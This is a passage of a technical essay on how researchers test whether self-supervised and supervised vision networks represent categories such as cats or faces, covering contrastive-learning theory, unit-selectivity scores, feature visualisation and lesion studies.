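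Caron and colleagues take the maps to show that the network learns "class-specific features", but this doesn't follow. An outline separates a cat from a sofa in one photograph. To categorise the cat, a network must also treat it like the cats in other photographs and unlike the dogs. A network that highlighted whatever was in the foreground could produce excellent outlines without distinguishing cats from dogs. *Image Segmentation-based Unsupervised Multiple Objects Discovery* (2022) uses DINO's features this way, turning them into outlines that can train a detector to find objects without categorising them.

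Conversely, a network can classify photographs well but produce poor maps. The network trained with labels in the table above does this, naming about 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly. During the training of DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues found that accuracy at classifying whole photographs kept rising while accuracy at labelling individual regions began to fall after about 200,000 steps. They restored the lost accuracy by adding the term ‖XₛXₛᵀ − X_GX_Gᵀ‖², where Xₛ contains the student's patch embeddings and X_G those from an earlier stage of training. This term keeps the similarities between patches close to what they were before the decline. The evidence that DINO groups photographs by category is therefore the vote among neighbours rather than its maps.

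The outlines do not depend on training without labels either. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) reports similar maps from a network of a different design, trained with labels. *Siamese Masked Autoencoders* (2023) describes a network trained on video whose maps follow the boundaries of objects, and attributes this to the way objects move. When a thing moves in one piece, a viewer can separate it from its surroundings without knowing what it is.

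### Why categories can emerge anyway

Different cats end up close together even though the objective only pairs a photograph with itself. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation based on a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is a possible view of an image, and the link between two views is weighted by the probability that augmentation will produce that pair from a single photograph. A close crop of one tabby's fur could nearly as well have come from another tabby, so views of the two cats are linked. Two very different French bulldogs may share no views, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them.

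Suppose there are only two cats and two cars, and treat all the views of one image as a single point. Each image has a weight of 0.6 with itself, 0.3 with the other member of its category and 0.05 with each of the remaining two. The table of weights is

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cat 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Car 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
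| Car 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

We can give every image a number, then replace each number with the weighted average of the numbers of the images that image is linked to. Some patterns of numbers keep their shape and only shrink. These are the eigenvectors of the table, and the factor by which each shrinks is its eigenvalue. If the cats have +1 and the cars −1, each cat's new number is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8 and each car's is −0.8, so the eigenvalue is 0.8.

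| Cat 1, cat 2, car 1, car 2 | Eigenvalue | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.8 | Cats from cars |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.3 | One cat from the other |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.3 | One car from the other |

The link to training is a loss that HaoChen and colleagues designed to resemble SimCLR's:

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²].

Here f(x) is the embedding of a view x, x⁺ is another view of the same photograph, x⁻ is a view drawn at random, and E is an average. The first term rewards agreement between partners, and the second penalises any overlap between random pairs. Apart from a constant, their sum equals the squared error from approximating the table of weights (after a standard rescaling) by products of embeddings. The best approximation with k numbers per image uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so training recovers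 these eigenvectors, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect a linear probe.

With two numbers per image, the best embedding is (0.5, 0.45) for both cats and (0.5, −0.45) for both cars. The product of the two cat embeddings is then 0.45, halfway between a cat's link to itself (0.6) and its link to the other cat (0.3). The embedding can't also distinguish the two cats, and merging them adds less error than merging a cat with a car. With four numbers per image, it could represent every photograph separately. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but there are far more possible photographs than that.

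However, nothing in this calculation refers to cats. Suppose cat 1 and car 1 are on grass, and cat 2 and car 2 are in snow. If pairs that share a background have links of 0.3 and all other pairs have links of 0.05, the eigenvalues are again 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3. But the second pattern is now 1, −1, 1, −1, so the same method has learned to separate grass from snow. The eigenvalue of the pattern that separates cats from cars has dropped to 0.3.

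Real photographs have links of both kinds. If the weight is 0.2 for a shared category, 0.15 for a shared background and 0.05 for neither, the eigenvalue is 0.6 for the division into cats and cars and 0.5 for the division into grass and snow. An embedding with three numbers keeps both divisions. A researcher who tests the network with labels for either division, whether animals and vehicles or grass and snow, will then find that it has learned those categories.

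HaoChen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on a linear probe's error. Suppose that someone could guess the category from a single view with an error rate of at most α, and that the graph has at most m clusters. Let ρ measure how well connected each cluster is internally. However the graph is divided into m + 1 parts, at least one part has a share ρ or more of its weight on links to the others. In the first cat-and-car example, m is 2 and ρ is 0.4, because a third part can only come from splitting a pair, and a lone cat has 40% of its weight on links to other images. If the embedding has more than 2m numbers and the network can represent the best solution, the probe's error is at most about α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithms.

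The theorem depends heavily on the condition on α, which requires augmentation to create hardly any links between categories. HaoChen and colleagues consider this realistic, since cropping and recolouring will almost never turn a husky and a Birman cat into the same picture. They may well be right about whole animals, though a small crop of white fur is less clear. The theorem explains how a network can recover groups that the photographs and augmentations already contain, but not why those groups should be cats and cars. It also applies to any grouping made of whole clusters, so if huskies, Birman cats and teapots each form a cluster, "huskies and teapots" is as easy to read out as "animals".

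The proof applies to the paper's own loss, which performed about as well as SimCLR's in the paper's tests. It also applies to all possible photographs, because almost no two photographs in an actual training set share a view. The network therefore has to generalise from the cat photographs it is trained on to the chains of possible cat photographs that would connect them.

### What no method can do without assumptions

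*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) shows a more general limit on what images alone can provide. An embedding is disentangled if each factor that varies in the world, such as an object's size or its brightness, changes only one number in the embedding. The paper's theorem states that if images arise from two or more independent factors z, with density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ), then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every factor.

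Suppose pictures of a cat vary in size, z₁, and brightness, z₂, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution. Describing the pictures by these mixtures therefore predicts the same collection of pictures as describing them by size and brightness. A method that has only the pictures cannot determine which description is right, and any representation it learns that is disentangled with respect to one will be entangled with respect to the other.

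The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible collection, but it does not rule out success on real photographs. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right description, if their built-in assumptions suit it. The theorem is also about separating factors, which is more than a network needs to do to group cats together. Augmentations add information that the images alone lack, because they specify which differences between pictures should not count.

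To support the theorem with experiments, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 autoencoders, using six methods on seven sets of simple or artificial images. The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. The objective and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels. Settings chosen on one dataset by one measure, then judged on another dataset by another measure, did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time. Researchers therefore still needed labels to find the good networks, just as they had used labels to find the face unit in 2012.

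### How much the augmentations give away

People choose augmentations knowing what they want the network to recognise. Chen and colleagues found that no single augmentation was enough for SimCLR to learn good features. With random cropping alone, the network could match views almost perfectly and still learn poor features, probably because two crops of one photograph tend to have the same mixture of colours. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut and also links a black cat to a ginger one in the graph.

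Increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of its usual strength to full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. For a network trained with labels, the same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. A network trained with labels already learns from them when to ignore colour, so the distortion seems to supply some of the knowledge that labels would otherwise provide.

That knowledge suits some categories better than others. Lao points out that mirroring a picture leaves most objects recognisable but can change the meaning of a road sign. Moummad (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, trained networks on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 plant species and found the usual augmentations poorly suited to telling species apart. Training with augmentations designed for plants worked nearly as well as training with labels. This is the clearest case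 of people building their knowledge of a category into the augmentations.

Moutakanni and colleagues provide the best evidence for the opposite view. They trained DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, with and without the usual augmentations on collections of about 1 million to 142 million images. Augmentations train the network to ignore the changes they make, and they also give it more varied pictures to learn from. To separate these effects, the team applied the same recolouring, blurring and mirroring to every crop of a photograph. The pictures still varied, but matching the crops no longer required the network to ignore those changes. Accuracy was only a little over 1 percentage point lower than with the usual augmentations on the smallest collection, and 0.4 points lower on the largest. Most of the benefit therefore came from the extra variety.

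They then removed everything except masking and cropping at a fixed scale. On the largest collection, a linear probe on ImageNet scored 83.4%, against 84.4% with all the augmentations. The gap was wider on a test of plant and animal species, at 71.4% against 73.6%. The gap also grew with network size when the training set stayed the same. But in an earlier experiment on about a million images, SimCLR had lost 27.6 points with only cropping and resizing. With enough photographs, a network can learn most of these categories without changes to colour, blurring or mirroring.

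Removing the advice sometimes helped. It raised accuracy on a road-sign test from 80.3% to 85.1%, as Lao's example might suggest. But mirroring can't be the whole explanation, because a version that resized its crops without mirroring them scored only 76.3%.

Training still relied on some human guidance even when it used only cropping and resizing. When Moutakanni and colleagues trained this way on their smallest collection, settings meant for larger collections gave 49.6% on ImageNet, while settings tuned for the smallest one gave 78.7%. Researchers use labelled tests to tell good settings from bad ones, so labels can influence a network even if it isn't trained on them.

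Cropping also assumes that two parts of one photograph belong together. This is usually true of a close-up of a cat, but in a street scene one crop may show a bicycle and the other a shop window. Matching them links two categories that the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues requires to be separate. How often this happens depends on which photographs people took and kept. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from Instagram, but one training batch in ten came entirely from ImageNet, whose photographs people had collected to illustrate a list of 1,000 categories.

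## When a unit counts as selective for a category

A linear probe or a vote among neighbours tests a whole embedding. To say that one unit stands for lamps or faces, researchers need a score for that unit alone, and the scores in use can disagree badly. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the main ones on the same units and concluded that the popular scores had made mediocre units look like detectors. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, use the same weights at every position in an image.)

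### One lamp unit, four scores

Suppose a network processes 100,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show lamps. The 60 photographs that activate one unit most strongly all show lamps. The unit's mean activation is 0.8 for lamps and 0.1 for everything else. If we say the unit fires whenever its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, then at the best threshold it fires for 400 lamps and 4,950 other images.

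| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the top 60 | 60 / 60 | 1.0 |
| Mean-activation index | (0.8 − 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.1) | 0.78 |
| Informedness | 0.40 + 0.95 − 1 | 0.35 |
| Lamps as a share of all images that make it fire | 400 / 5,350 | 7.5% |

Precision is the share of a unit's top images that belong to one category. In an early study that Gale and colleagues describe, people looked at each unit's top 60 images, and a unit counted as an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. The lamp unit is well above this threshold, but its top 60 images include only 6% of the lamps. Precision doesn't account for the other 940 lamps or the thousands of other things that also make the unit fire.

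The mean-activation index (class-conditional mean activation selectivity) is the difference between a unit's mean activation for a category and its mean activation for all other images, divided by the sum of the two means. Gale and colleagues point out that a unit responding only to one photograph of a lamp scores 1, the maximum. A unit whose activation is slightly higher for every lamp than for any other image separates lamps from other images perfectly, but it can score as little as 0.06.

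Informedness is the hit rate plus the specificity minus one. The hit rate is the share of lamps that make the unit fire, here 400 out of 1,000. The specificity is the share of other images that do not make it fire, here 94,050 out of 99,000. A perfect detector scores 1, while a unit that always fires or never fires scores 0.

Only 7.5% of the images that make the unit fire show lamps, but this figure depends on how rare lamps are. If half the photographs showed lamps and the unit still fired for 40% of lamps and 5% of other images, 89% of the images that made it fire would show lamps. Informedness would still be 0.35. Accuracy, the score behind the 2012 face unit's 81.7%, also depends on rarity. The lamp unit classifies 94.5% of the photographs correctly, whereas a unit that never fired would classify 99% correctly.

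### Overlap with labelled regions

All four of these scores treat a photograph as a whole. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) also examined where in the photograph a unit responds. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the regions that show each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A unit here is a filter in a convolutional network, which produces a map of activations across the image. For each unit, they took the highest 0.5% of its activations across the collection and compared their locations with the marked regions for each concept. They calculated the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), as Caron and colleagues did for DINO's outlines, but summed the areas over the whole collection. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept was above 0.04.

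An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If a concept covers as much of the collection as the unit's map does, the unit can pass with only about 8% of its map on the concept. That is still far above chance, since a map placed at random would have only about 0.5% of its area there. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a different threshold would change the number of detectors, but report that it would not change which networks have more of them.

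A search through 1,197 concepts will always find a best match, so the method needs a control. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of their activations. The mixtures carried the same information but matched 80% fewer concepts. The original units therefore had some special connection to things people have words for, and their matches were not just a result of trying many concepts.

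The labels are less reliable. People accepted 71% of the method's labels for units in that layer, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. A unit that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary cannot get the right label, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) notes that the same unit can get a different label if researchers change the labelled collection. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) adds that overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit for the concept. The same is true of every score in this section, since none involves a lesion.

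### A test borrowed from brain imaging

Brain researchers look for face-selective regions by showing people faces and other things in a scanner, and testing which parts of the brain respond more to faces. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, applied this procedure, called a functional localiser, to the units of a network. They used 288 images each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and 144 scrambled images. For each unit they compared faces with every other category by a t-test, whose usual form is

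t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where μ is the mean activation for a category, s its standard deviation and n the number of images. A unit counted as face-selective if its activation was significantly higher for faces than for each of the others, after a correction for the large number of tests.

A significant difference can be small, because t also grows with the number of images. With 288 images per category, two means a quarter of a standard deviation apart give a t of 3, which is normally significant. If the activations follow bell curves, a unit with this difference activates more for a random face than for a random object only 57% of the time. The lamp unit, with its 100,000 photographs, would have a t of about 22 if its activations had a standard deviation of 1.

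Prince and colleagues also tried a rule based on the size of the difference, which required a unit's mean activation for faces to be at least twice its mean for every other category. The two rules selected different numbers of units in some layers, but the selected units had very similar average responses to new images. This suggests that the choice between the rules matters little. However, neither rule requires a unit to fire for most faces or stay inactive for most other things.

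### Butterflies and buses

Gale and colleagues ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers.

In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units analysed had a mean-activation index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The index can hardly identify special units if two thirds of the layer scores that high. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common category among its top images was orangutans.

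No unit in any of the three layers separated a category perfectly from everything else. The best was a unit for monarch butterflies, but only 8% of monarch images activated it more strongly than every image from the other categories.

Another monarch unit shows how far the scores can diverge. Its precision was 0.98, since 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 monarch images, and the unit's activation was zero for 72 of them. Its mean-activation index was 0.92. Its informedness was 0.82, but at the threshold that gave this score, about 99% of the images that made it fire did not show monarchs.

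Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest one reasonable standard is that, at some threshold, a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The lamp unit meets neither condition at its best threshold. The monarch unit has far too many false alarms at the loose threshold and far too many misses at the strict one. Gale and colleagues conclude that the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things.

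Network Dissection had labelled some units in two other networks as bus detectors. On 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses, all of these units had a higher mean activation for buses than for other things. But for every unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most were not of buses. One unit had an IoU of 0.11, nearly three times the threshold, and no buses at all in its top 100. Some of the discrepancy may arise because Network Dissection had scored the units on a different set of images, Broden, and on regions rather than whole photographs. Even so, taking "bus detector" literally would lead to very poor predictions of which ImageNet photographs activate these units most.

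### Is the test too harsh?

The 99% figure for the monarch unit is less damning than it sounds, because monarchs made up only 0.17% of the photographs. Even if a unit fired for every monarch and just 1% of the other images, monarchs would be only about 15% of the images that made it fire. Judging a unit fairly therefore also requires its hit rate and specificity. The monarch unit does quite well on both measures, so it is right to call it selective.

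The unit is probably not a good detector of something broader, such as butterflies. At the loose threshold, it fires for tens of thousands of images, but ImageNet has only several thousand photographs of butterflies of any kind.

A more technical objection to informedness comes from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which put 18 scores through two tests. Both tests started with the correct label for a unit. The first removed the label from a random half of the images that had it, and the second added it to randomly chosen images until twice as many had it. A sound score should fall in both tests, because the label becomes too narrow in the first and too broad in the second. Precision among the top images failed the second test. For example, the lamp unit would score 1.0 for both "lamp" and "household object". The difference between mean activations failed the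 first test, as did a rescaled version of informedness.

Informedness fails because relabelling many of a rare category's images barely changes it. If a unit fires for all 1,000 lamps and nothing else, and 500 of the lamps are then relabelled as "not lamps", the hit rate is still 1. The specificity drops only to 99,000/99,500, so informedness drops from 1 to 0.995, and the rarer the category is, the smaller the drop. IoU passed both tests, and so did the F1 score, which is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the number of images labelled with the category and the number that make the unit fire. For the relabelled lamps, F1 drops from 1 to 0.67.

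Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to find the best label for a unit, whereas Gale and colleagues wanted to know whether a unit detects a given category. Informedness is a poor guide to the best label, but it is still useful for judging a detector as long as the share of false alarms appears next to it. The units also score poorly on F1. The lamp unit has an F1 of 0.13 at the threshold that maximizes its informedness. The monarch unit has an F1 of 0.09 at the strict threshold and about 0.02 at the loose one, though a threshold between the two might give a higher score.

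### The same question for self-supervised networks

AlexNet learned from labels, so we can't infer from it how selective a network's units become without them. No published study appears to have run Gale and colleagues' full comparison on a self-supervised network, though several have run parts of it.

Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to networks that had learned by colouring in grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, tracking things in video and similar tasks. All used AlexNet's design or one derived from it. They had many texture detectors but fewer object detectors than networks trained on labelled scenes. The detectors also varied with the training task. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colours as input.

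*Learning Sight from Sound* (2017) reports a similar comparison based on each unit's top images. In a network trained on tracking, 72 of 256 units responded to recognisable things, many of them "stuff" such as grass and water. In one trained on camera motion, 27 did. These counts have the same weakness as precision. Later methods have also far outperformed the ones compared here, so the counts are a poor guide to DINO or SimCLR. The more recent *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) still relies on a weak score, applying the mean-activation index to self-supervised networks.

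*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) comes closest to a modern answer. It compares DINOv2 with a network of the same design trained on ImageNet labels. It measures each unit by AUC, the probability that the unit gives a random image from a category a higher score than a random image from outside it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

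| Category | Best unit in DINOv2 | Best unit in the network trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | 0.819 | 0.808 |
| Cats | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Furniture | 0.749 | 0.729 |
| Birds | 0.701 | 0.744 |
| Dogs | 0.666 | 0.758 |

DINOv2's best unit for each category passed an AUC of 0.70 in 9 of the 12 categories tested, compared with 11 for the network trained with labels. So DINOv2 has units that are selective for broad categories, and they are not far behind the other network's. But neither network has a unit that is close to a cat detector. If a unit's activations for cats and for other things followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.78 would mean that, at its best threshold, it fired for about 71% of cats and 29% of everything else. Because 13 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of cat, only about 3% of the images that made it fire would show cats. Gale and colleagues'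 conclusion about AlexNet therefore probably holds for DINOv2 too, at least for its single units.

Researchers have tested features made from several units more strictly than single units. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) extracted features from DINOv2 and from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few active features, and matched the resulting features to human labels by F1. Because a larger set of features is more likely to contain a good match by chance, they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder. They also made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one, and checked whether the matched features changed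 accordingly. This guards against features that respond to a thing's usual surroundings rather than the thing itself. Similar pairs would be a good test for single units.

### Face units in networks that have learned nothing

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and did not train it. They looked for units that responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces, using 200 images of each. In the last convolutional layer, where they counted each position of a filter as a separate unit, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units met this criterion. If face-selective units appear without training, finding them in a trained network is not good evidence that it learned them.

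Luck can't explain the result, even though Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. A single comparison at their significance level would let through only about 22 units by chance, and each unit had to pass five comparisons. The images were also matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. The units responded less to scrambled or upside-down faces than to intact, upright ones, and more to four new sets of faces than to other things.

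Baek and colleagues attribute the face-selective units to the simple, consistent layout of faces. Images with the same layout produce similar activations even in a random network, and some units will by chance respond more to that pattern than to others. The team also found selective units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including gazanias, round flowers with a dark centre. Categories whose images clustered more tightly in the layer's activations tended to have more selective units.

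Two later studies looked for the same effect and found that it did not hold up. Prince and colleagues ran their localiser on an untrained AlexNet, and 14.6% of the units in one late layer counted as selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% in the trained network. (Baek and colleagues' much lower figure of 0.6% is for faces only, in a different layer and with a stricter test.) These units had an average t of 6.6, about half that of the selective units in the trained network. Prince and colleagues then tested the selective units from both networks on a second set of images, in colour rather than grey and with a wider variety of objects. Only the units from the trained network kept their preferences.

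In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) picked candidate units for faces and scenes with one set of images and counted them as selective only if the preference held in two others, one in colour on white backgrounds and one in black and white on scrambled backgrounds. Candidates from the last stage of eight self-supervised networks met this requirement, but those from the trained networks' early layers and from an untrained network of the same design did not.

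These results may not contradict those of Baek and colleagues, whose units did respond to new faces. That check used new sets of faces only, whereas the later studies also replaced the objects, scenes and bodies. A unit that responds to a pale oval with dark spots may separate faces from one set of chairs and hands but not from a more varied set of objects. The networks also differed in design, so the dispute is not entirely settled. But two groups have now found the same failure in two designs, and Prince and colleagues chose their units with images from the same source as Baek and colleagues. The untrained units are therefore best understood as selective for one collection of images, not for faces.

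A unit should count as selective for a category only if its preference is significant in one set of images and also holds in images from another source, in which the other categories are different too. This is a stricter test than holding back some images from the same collection, because held-back images share any peculiarities of lighting, framing or background with the rest.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

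In 2012, Le and colleagues computed a blurry face from their face unit. This was an early example of feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to maximise a unit's activation. Such pictures are memorable, and many people find them more convincing than a table of hit rates.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a picture of this kind can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to a trained network, including a classifier that distinguishes photographs from computed images. The altered unit responded to feathers in photographs as before, but for computed images it passed on the activation of a different unit, so its visualisation could show a doughnut or even the *Mona Lisa*. When they altered the whole output layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

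Nobody had tampered with the 2012 network, so Geirhos and colleagues' test of an ordinary network is more relevant. They used Inception-V1, a network trained with labels, and computed images for its output units, whose categories are known. If the image computed for the cat unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should produce activations similar to those for photographs of cats in the earlier layers too. They measured similarity on a scale where two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. The computed images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own category through about the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

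Two units can also have identical visualisations but respond differently to other images. Suppose both units' activations depend only on how face-like an image is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first unit's activation equals the face-likeness. The second unit's activation is 0 up to a face-likeness of 0.99 and then climbs steeply to 1. Both have their highest activation for the same perfect face and their lowest for the same blank image, so a visualisation would give identical pictures. But for a photograph with a face-likeness of 0.9, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, nobody can use the two extreme images to predict other activations with a guarantee better than that of always guessing the midpoint. The proof concerns the worst case, and real units may be more predictable, but the pictures alone can't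 show that they are.

People cannot easily interpret most of these pictures. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers images computed for AlexNet's units, using a method designed to make the images realistic. At least 80% of the volunteers saw a familiar object in the images for 59% of output units, but for only 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the layer after it. Volunteers saw dogs in the images for one hidden unit, and the photograph that activated it most was a retriever, but the category with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

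Later methods are designed to make the pictures look more natural. *VITAL* (2025) aligns the computed images with the distribution of real ones. This may make them easier to understand, but a more realistic picture still shows only one extreme of what a unit does. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) recommends also looking at what fails to activate a unit, and points out that a supposed banana feature is not very selective for bananas if it also responds to duck bills. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to suggest what a unit might respond to, and other methods to confirm it.

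Baek and colleagues' untrained units show why confirmation matters. The team computed the units' preferred images by two methods, and both gave images with a recognisable face-like layout. One method used an image generator trained on ImageNet, which could have supplied some of the realism, but the other built its images from blurred spots. Anyone who saw only those images would have expected the units to tell faces from other things in any reasonable set of photographs.

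## Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words in later self-supervised networks

A unit can respond strongly to a category without helping the network recognise it, so you can't tell from its selectivity score whether it helps. Testing this requires lesioning the unit, and in 2024 Prince and colleagues lesioned the units that they had identified with their brain-imaging localiser.

### What a network loses without its face units

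The network had AlexNet's design and learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, using the Barlow Twins objective. The localiser identified separate groups of units for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and the share of units in these groups grew from the early layers to the late ones. It identified similar groups in a network trained with labels and in one trained with another self-supervised objective, though the latter had fewer body units.

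A self-supervised network has no output for "beagle" or "padlock", so a lesion can't impair its recognition of either until someone adds a classifier. Prince and colleagues added one by training a linear probe on a late layer with ImageNet's labels. They penalised the use of many connections, which left about 85% of the probe's weights close to zero and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With the network intact, the right category was among the probe's five best guesses for 61.5% of photographs, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

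They then set all the face units in seven successive layers to zero and, without retraining anything, measured the accuracy for each of the 1,000 categories again. They did the same for the body, scene and word units. Some categories will appear to lose a lot of accuracy by chance, so they used half of each category's test photographs to find the ten categories whose accuracy fell most after each lesion, and the other half to measure how much it fell.

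Removing the face units lowered top-5 accuracy by an average of 53.2 points in the ten categories it affected most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy in those same ten by 2.4 points. Across all 1,000 categories, the losses from the face and scene lesions had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation between pairs of lesions was 0.02. So the ten categories were not just ones that lose accuracy after any damage to the network.

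As a control, Prince and colleagues removed the same number of units from each layer at random, and the losses hardly varied between categories. The pattern therefore depends on which units are removed, not just how many. But random units have nothing in common, so this control can't show that faces are a special case. Removing units that all respond to guitars, or to wet surfaces, might well produce its own pattern of losses.

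The more strongly a category had activated a group of units, the more the network's accuracy on that category tended to fall when the group was lesioned. The average correlation was −0.57, so activation accounts for only about a third of the variation in the losses. Prince and colleagues suggest that the relationship arises partly because the network replaces negative activations with zero, so only positive ones carry information to the next layer.

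The lesions also lowered the accuracy of a classifier that had learned from labels. They show that ImageNet's categories can be read out through these units, but not that the network needed the units for its training task of matching two views of one photograph. A smaller experiment avoids this problem. When Prince and colleagues silenced the face units in only the first five layers, the sixth layer's response to faces fell sharply compared with its response to other things. The face units in different layers therefore form a connected route that developed without labels.

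A lesion shows what one trained network depends on, but recognition may not require it. Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, trained networks without labels on Ecoset, an image collection meant to represent the things people commonly encounter. They split the networks' responses into a few main components, three of which were selective for places, faces and food respectively. A network trained on the same objects with the backgrounds cut away did not develop robust selectivity for any of the three, but it categorised images about as well as those trained on the full images. Face units are evidently one way to organise the information, and a network can categorise images without them.

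### Dogs, seat belts and insects

ImageNet has no category for faces, and the categories most impaired by the face lesion included several dog breeds, "seat belt" and "cradle". The body lesion mainly affected animals and clothes, and the scene lesion affected places and large objects. The word lesion impaired "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket", but also several kinds of insect.

Seat belts and cradles are the easiest to explain, because photographs of them usually include a person or a baby, and a classifier trained on labels will use any clue that helps. The units can therefore be face units and still contribute to recognising a seat belt.

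The dogs are more of a problem for the name "face unit". More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so features of dogs' heads are very useful to a network that learns to tell these photographs apart. The localiser contained human faces but no animals, so a unit that responded to mammals' heads in general, or mainly to dogs' heads and somewhat less to people's, would have been labelled a face unit. Prince and colleagues point out that pictures of animals also produce a moderate to high response in the face regions of the human brain. This makes the units more like the brain, but it also suggests that "face" should include animals' faces for both the units and the brain regions.

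Prince and colleagues offer two explanations for why the word units respond to insects. ImageNet contains little writing, so the units may have had few words to learn from. Alternatively, early experience with thin-lined things such as insects may provide features that reading later uses. An earlier brain-imaging study found that one of the brain's word areas responds more to insects than to chairs or cars. On either explanation, the units probably respond to something like thin, high-contrast strokes, and words were the best example of these among the localiser's pictures.

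A unit's function can be identified by the test pictures that activate it most or by what the network can no longer do when the unit is removed. Word units respond most to words, but removing them mainly damages the recognition of padlocks and of insects such as beetles, so "word unit" is a poor name. "Face unit" is a better name if dogs' faces count as faces, since removing those units impairs the recognition of dogs.

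A more direct test of a face unit would use a face-recognition task. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, suppressed the face-selective units of a model that handles images, sound and language. The model became much worse at identifying faces, while its performance on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. The 339 suppressed units had only a weak preference for faces, of about 0.36 standard deviations. If activations follow bell curves, a unit with that preference activates more for a random face than for a random picture of something else only 60% of the time. A group of units can therefore be essential for identifying faces even if none of them is close to a face detector. But AlKhamissi and colleagues built their model from one that had learned from language, so the result doesn't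 show whether face units can develop without labels.

### Predicting the brain's responses

Prince and colleagues also compared their units with 11 category-selective regions in the brains of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs while being scanned. The usual method predicts the response of each voxel, a small cube of the scanned brain, from a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, using whichever weights fit best. Prince and colleagues instead predicted the voxels in each region using only units selective for the same category, such as face units for face regions. They also allowed no negative weights and kept as many weights as possible at zero.

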